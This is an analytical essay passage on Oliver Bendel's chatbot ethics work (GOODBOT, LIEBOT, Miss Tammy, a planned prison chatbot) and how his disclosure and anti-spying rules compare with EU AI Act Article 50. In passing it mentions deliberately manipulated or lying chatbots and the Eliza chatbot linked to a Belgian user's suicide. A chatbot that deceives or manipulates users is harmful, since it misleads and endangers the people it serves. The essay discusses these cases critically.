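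If Bendel's concept is sound, the host should tell his visitor about the device and offer to switch off the microphone, which would be little trouble for him. She could also unplug the device herself, a mild form of informational self-defence, but she ought to ask first because it is in someone else's kitchen.

### Language models and companions

Bendel's 2016 remark that chatbots are usually just adapted full-text search engines no longer fits. A full-text search finds stored passages that contain the user's words, while a large language model composes new text. His 2013 view that machines could hardly master human language is also out of date. But his definition of agents as autonomous and goal-directed suits today's systems better than it suited most of those he had in mind.

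His own recent chatbots run on language models, and their rules take a different form. For Miss Tammy, a chatbot that helps pupils settle conflicts, Myriam Rellstab and Bendel used written instructions and a collection of netiquettes, the codes of conduct of online communities. They had pupils aged 14 to 16 compare it with the unmodified GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. Miss Tammy did significantly better in politeness, appropriateness and clarity, according to their summary in *Abstracts*, which doesn't give the number of pupils. All three measures concern the chatbot's replies, so the test didn't examine what information it gets from pupils who describe their quarrels to it.

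Observing users has become easier too. BESTBOT needed face recognition added to its text analysis, but many current models process text, images and sound. Bendel's project ECHO, which began in October 2025, uses such a model to analyse music and explain it to children and laypeople. A developer could use the same kind of model to analyse a user's voice.

Bendel also compares today's chatbots with LIEBOT. In his 2025 post *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines*, he distinguishes models that make mistakes, where intent is absent or hard to prove, from models that somebody has manipulated. He says that ChatGPT and similar systems pursue a political agenda. By his own standard, this claim needs proof of intent, which he does not offer in the post. A political slant in a model's answers could also come from its training data without anyone planning it.

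His position on emergencies has changed little. *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, another post on his platform, revisits whether a chatbot should be able to call the police automatically, a question he discussed as early as 2013. The post describes this as risky and perhaps impractical with millions of users. It says that support and emergency numbers still seem effective, but cites no evidence for this. An automatic call would also be far more intrusive than looking up the user's country, since the police would need to know who and where the user is.

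Bendel's tone about companion chatbots has become more relaxed. In 2018, he wrote that projects like Replika, a chatbot that tries to become like its individual user, make us shudder. When the media reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an erotic function, he responded with amusement in *GPT-AfterDark is Coming* (2025) and predicted that users would build animated figures for it themselves if OpenAI didn't. This fits his rule against moralising. But people reveal more about themselves in an erotic chat than when they ask about a delivery, and he doesn't discuss in the post what happens to the conversations. He does name privacy and intimacy as concerns in a recent paper on wearable social robots, small devices that disabled users carry on their bodies and that are always ready to respond.

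The conflict between help and observation may be sharpest in a project for Swiss prisons. *A Virtual Buddy for Inmates* describes a planned chatbot meant to talk with inmates, reduce their loneliness and strengthen their social and digital skills. Bendel is responsible for the project, which Tamara Siegmann leads. Inmates have little access to digital technology and spend several hours a day in their cells, so the chatbot could increase their informational autonomy by giving them access to information. But prison staff might well want to know what inmates confide to it, and inmates have few people to talk to instead. GOODBOT's last resort is to give an emergency number, which may be of little use to somebody in a cell without a telephone. The chatbot might then be able to help only by alerting the staff, which would make it the informer that rule 6 forbids.

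## From ethical debate to the regulation of AI

GOODBOT's seven rules bound only the students who built it. A company that sells chatbots could ignore them, so someone has to decide whether that should be allowed. In 2012 Bendel trusted argument more than regulation, and he ended his article for Netzmedien with the motto "Diskurs statt Dekret" (discourse, not decree).

### Discourse, not decree

The motto is mainly about education. Bendel wanted schools, universities and employers to teach information ethics on a scientific basis and independently of particular companies. He hoped for enlightened pupils, staff and users who reflect on what they do. He said he wasn't calling for still more rules or more bureaucracy inside and outside organisations. Ethicists would supply reasons and proposals, and people would continue to discuss them online and at work. In UZ (2012), the UnternehmerZeitung's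 version of the article, he kept the motto but left out the sentence about rules and bureaucracy, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on that sentence.

One of Bendel's models is the netiquette of Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web. He describes it as something between a book of manners and a law. He thinks a company can adapt it for internal forums if staff treat it as the start of an ongoing discussion.

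Bendel is more doubtful about codes of conduct. He recalls that in 1944 the physicist Max Born suggested an international code of ethics for scientists to Albert Einstein, who replied that doctors had achieved astonishingly little with theirs. Bendel thinks a code should at least make people alert. Sometimes it can also support or protect them, but sometimes it only hides abuses. In the UZ version, he invites readers to find out which is true of the big IT companies.

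Bendel doesn't reject law in either version. He writes that ethical considerations can become legal provisions, but that by no means all law has grown out of justice. A good example, though not one he gives, is the census statute that the Federal Constitutional Court partly struck down in 1983. If ethical debate can lead to a statute, discourse and decree are less opposed than the motto suggests.

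### Who enforces a code?

In his 2015 article for Netzwoche, Bendel argues for corporate social responsibility, which he calls a guiding idea rather than a management concept. He ends with the hope that more universities will study the subject and that enough companies will take their findings into account.

Ethical debate alone is unlikely to restrain a company that profits from collecting its customers' data. Suppose two companies sell voice assistants. One deletes all recordings after a day, while the other keeps them to target advertising and can therefore charge less. Customers can't see how each company handles their recordings. An ethicist might convince the second company's manager that the practice is wrong, but however good the argument, the manager may still fear losing customers to a third company by stopping. A rule that binds all three companies removes that fear. Netiquette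 was easier to enforce because the members of a newsgroup could see a breach, suffered from it themselves and could rebuke the offender.

Discourse still matters in such a market, because customers won't ask for short storage periods until somebody has explained why storage matters, and legislators need reasons too. But nobody can verify through discussion that a company has deleted its recordings.

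In *The moral of the machine*, an undated Teachtoday interview, Bendel says that nobody has to subordinate their life to morals, and he explicitly includes companies. This fits his dislike of moralising, but it leaves an ethicist with little to say to a company that understands the ethical argument and still puts profit first.

Bendel addresses enforcement most clearly in *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (2016), his written answers to the German parliament's committee on the digital agenda for a hearing on 22 June 2016. He says that computer scientists should follow a code of ethics or at least keep it in mind, but he calls the codes of the German and Swiss computing societies a "toothless tiger". Membership is voluntary, and the societies can do little more than expel an offender, which would affect only a fraction of the profession.

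Company codes have a different weakness, which he doesn't discuss. Managers can discipline staff who break the code, but outsiders usually can't discipline the managers. Unlike doctors, programmers don't need a licence to practise, so they can't be barred from working by losing one. The wording of a code therefore probably matters less than who can act when somebody breaks it.

In the same answers, Bendel calls for a good deal of regulation. He wants higher standards of protection for workers and suggests a quota for robots. He says people must be able to inspect, check and, where appropriate, delete their data, and refers to informational self-determination. He also wants limits on algorithmic decisions. He says a machine's output should be predictable and comprehensible, and should only be a suggestion, with a human making the decision. He has little objection to police forecasts about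 places, but he sees a problem when the police target individuals against whom they have no evidence.

Bendel is less confident about technical transparency. Companies could publish their source code, but mainly experts would understand it, so the transparency might be a sham unless those experts explain the code to the public. He sees responsibility as running "from top to bottom", with politicians and managers bearing more of it than programmers. He notes that he is not a lawyer and keeps his remarks on legal reform brief.

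Bendel did not necessarily change his mind between the two texts, since he wrote the 2012 one for business readers and the 2016 one for legislators who had asked him which rules they needed. Still, "discourse before decree" would describe the two texts together better than his motto does.

### The hearing in Brussels

On 8 September 2016, Bendel presented "Moral and Immoral Machines" at the European Parliament in Brussels. According to *A Decade Before Article 50*, a post on his platform Robophilosophy, the Parliament had sought his advice on AI transparency.

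The agenda suggests that Bendel had a narrower role, speaking at a political group's public hearing rather than advising on a law at the request of the Parliament as a whole. The Green Working Group Robotics (2016), which consisted of five members of the Parliament, hosted the debate on the merging of humans and machines. Bendel shared an hour, including questions, with the author Yvonne Hofstetter and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Other speakers included the chairman of a cyborg association and a woman who had built an artificial pancreas. The invitation, Greens/EFA's *Merging of man and machine* (2016), was open to anyone who registered, and the organisers streamed the debate online. They wanted to develop a position on whether and how to regulate such technology.

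According to Robophilosophy, Bendel presented GOODBOT, a chatbot that repeatedly reminded users it was merely a machine. The post describes this design but quotes no recommendation that legislators require it in other chatbots.

He comes closest to a recommendation in his answers to the German parliament that summer. He expected people to accept robots best if the robots didn't deny being machines and occasionally reminded users that they were. He calls this the "V-effect" for robots, apparently after the playwright Bertolt Brecht's technique of breaking the audience's illusion. He was predicting what users would accept and giving design advice, but he didn't ask for a legal duty.

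In November 2017, Bendel spoke online at a robotics conference held by the working group "Digital Europe". Discussing a care robot, he asked, "Should the robot make clear that it's just a machine?"

### What Article 50 requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned a similar idea into a legal duty. Article 50(1) applies to providers, roughly those who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. They must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI.

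Article 2 of the AI Act covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. A Swiss company that offers a chatbot in Germany must therefore comply. GOODBOT would probably be exempt, because the Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689 und die jeweils zugehörigen Erwägungsgründe* reprints Article 2 with the legislators' reasons.

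The duty also lapses when the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. This exception is the biggest difference from Bendel's design. He worried about users who drift into an illusory world, and such users may know what they are talking to. If a lonely man downloads an app advertised as an "AI friend" and talks to it every night for a year, the provider could argue that the use of AI is obvious. Even if the exception does not apply, the Act requires the information only by the time of the first interaction, while GOODBOT kept reminding its users.

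For a program that books a table by telephone, one sentence at the start is enough, and repeated reminders would only annoy the restaurant. For the lonely man, reminders might bring him back to reality, or he might stop noticing them. Bendel reports no test that would settle the question.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. However, the Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data. BESTBOT's camera analysis would count if a company offered it commercially, but GOODBOT's list of distressing words would not. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) draws attention to this gap in the Act's coverage of chatbots that recognise their users' emotions.

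According to the same paper, most chatbot providers will face little more than transparency duties unless the law classes their products as high-risk. The paper also mentions the Act's ban on manipulative systems. On one reading, that ban would cover Eliza, a chatbot that a Belgian man talked to for weeks before he killed himself. A transparency label probably would not have prevented his death.

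Users also can't learn from a label what happens to their conversations. The Act leaves that to data protection law, which still applies alongside it. Article 50 therefore covers much of Bendel's first rule for GOODBOT, on disclosure, but little of his sixth, against spying.

The Act applies in stages, and its transparency duties have applied to chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed amendments in a package known as the digital omnibus on AI. The proposal would give providers of generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to mark their output, but would not change the duty to disclose chatbots. The German digital industry association BVDW welcomed the package as a source of clarification and simplification in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine digitale Omnibus-Verordnung über KI*. The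 exact deadline for marking output from older systems depends on the final text of the amendments. Robophilosophy's post, published after the duties took effect, still quotes the 2024 wording of the chatbot duty.

A provider that violates Article 50 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. The computing societies have no comparable penalty. But according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the law, and Germany still hadn't done so in early 2026, after its governing coalition had collapsed. A draft law gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator.

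### Anticipation and influence

Bendel anticipated the chatbot duty. He published his rule in 2013 and presented GOODBOT in Brussels almost eight years before the Act became law. But others could have reached the same idea without him, since the question arises naturally once programs talk like people, as it did with Google's Duplex.

Recital 27, one of the reasons that precede the Act's articles, points to a closer source, the ethics guidelines that an expert group appointed by the Commission wrote in 2019. The group set out seven non-binding principles. The transparency principle includes making people aware that they are communicating with an AI system.

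One way Bendel's ideas could have reached the Commission is through Juho Heikkilä, who headed its robotics unit. According to a draft agenda, Heikkilä was due to speak at the 2016 hearing in the session after Bendel's. He may have heard Bendel's presentation, but the agenda can't show whether he arrived early enough to hear it or whether he passed anything on.

Showing that the presentation influenced Article 50 would require a document or a witness, such as a draft in which the expert group or the Commission cited Bendel or GOODBOT, or someone who worked on the text and remembers the presentation. The record of the five hosts is probably the most promising place to look, since they wanted to form a position. If one of them proposed a disclosure duty soon afterwards and referred to the hearing, that would be evidence of influence. Robophilosophy's post contains no such evidence, nor any claim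 that the presentation led to Article 50.

The history supports Bendel's general point from 2012 that ethical considerations can become law, because the experts' voluntary principle preceded a binding duty. It also fits his advice to the German parliament in 2016. He had previously criticised ethics commissions, but he then saw no alternative to them, provided their members were experts who argued methodically and didn't rely on religious conviction.

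### Bendel's statements since 2023

In *KI-basierte Textgeneratoren aus Sicht der Ethik*, Bendel (2024) warns that text generators might be restricted too much, for legal, ethical or moral reasons. He wants at least some business models to allow risky and explicit inputs and outputs. He objects to providers imposing their own moral rules when they refuse a request, and suggests that users could state in their profiles what they want and can tolerate. He doesn't mention the AI Act in the chapter, so his warning is not a judgment of it.

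Bendel's tone differs from 2016, when he asked for limits on algorithmic decisions. The two positions are compatible if the important question is who bears the consequences. A suspect can't opt out of a police forecast, while an adult who asks for an erotic story has chosen it. Bendel doesn't draw this distinction, and it wouldn't cover a user who asks for instructions to harm somebody else.

Bendel relies partly on competition and open-source models to reduce the market power of large companies. Open-source models may also help with a privacy problem he raises in the chapter. Prompts reveal a user's views, interests and tastes, and employees sometimes type in customers' data, which can violate informational autonomy. An open model that runs on the user's own computer keeps the prompts there. If another company hosts the model, that company may see the prompts, and the model's openness does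 little to protect privacy.

In ti&m's *Digital ethics*, an undated interview from after autumn 2023, Bendel was asked whether the development of AI worried him. He answered that "worry is a poor basis for making decisions". He also said that "in some contexts, we shouldn't use autonomous systems at all", partly because that would make it simpler to assign responsibility, which always lies with humans. He didn't say which contexts he meant, or whether the law should ban autonomous systems in them.

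On several other questions, no statement by Bendel from 2023 to 2026 is readily findable:

- **The AI Act as a whole.** The Robophilosophy post on Article 50 quotes the duty without assessing it.
- **The Act's rules on biometrics and emotion recognition.** The Act's bans, which include most emotion recognition at work and in schools, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Bendel's objections to face recognition concern the technology and don't reveal what he thinks of these rules.
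- **Swiss regulation.** Switzerland had no overarching AI law in October 2026, according to BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the country's communications office. In February, a government advisory board had discussed voluntary commitments by industries and codes of ethics, as described in Swiss Federal Administration's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Bendel's "toothless tiger" remark is relevant to such codes, but he made it ten years earlier about professional societies.
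- **Calls to pause the development of AI.** His remark about worry answered a question about his own feelings, so it doesn't count as a position on a pause.
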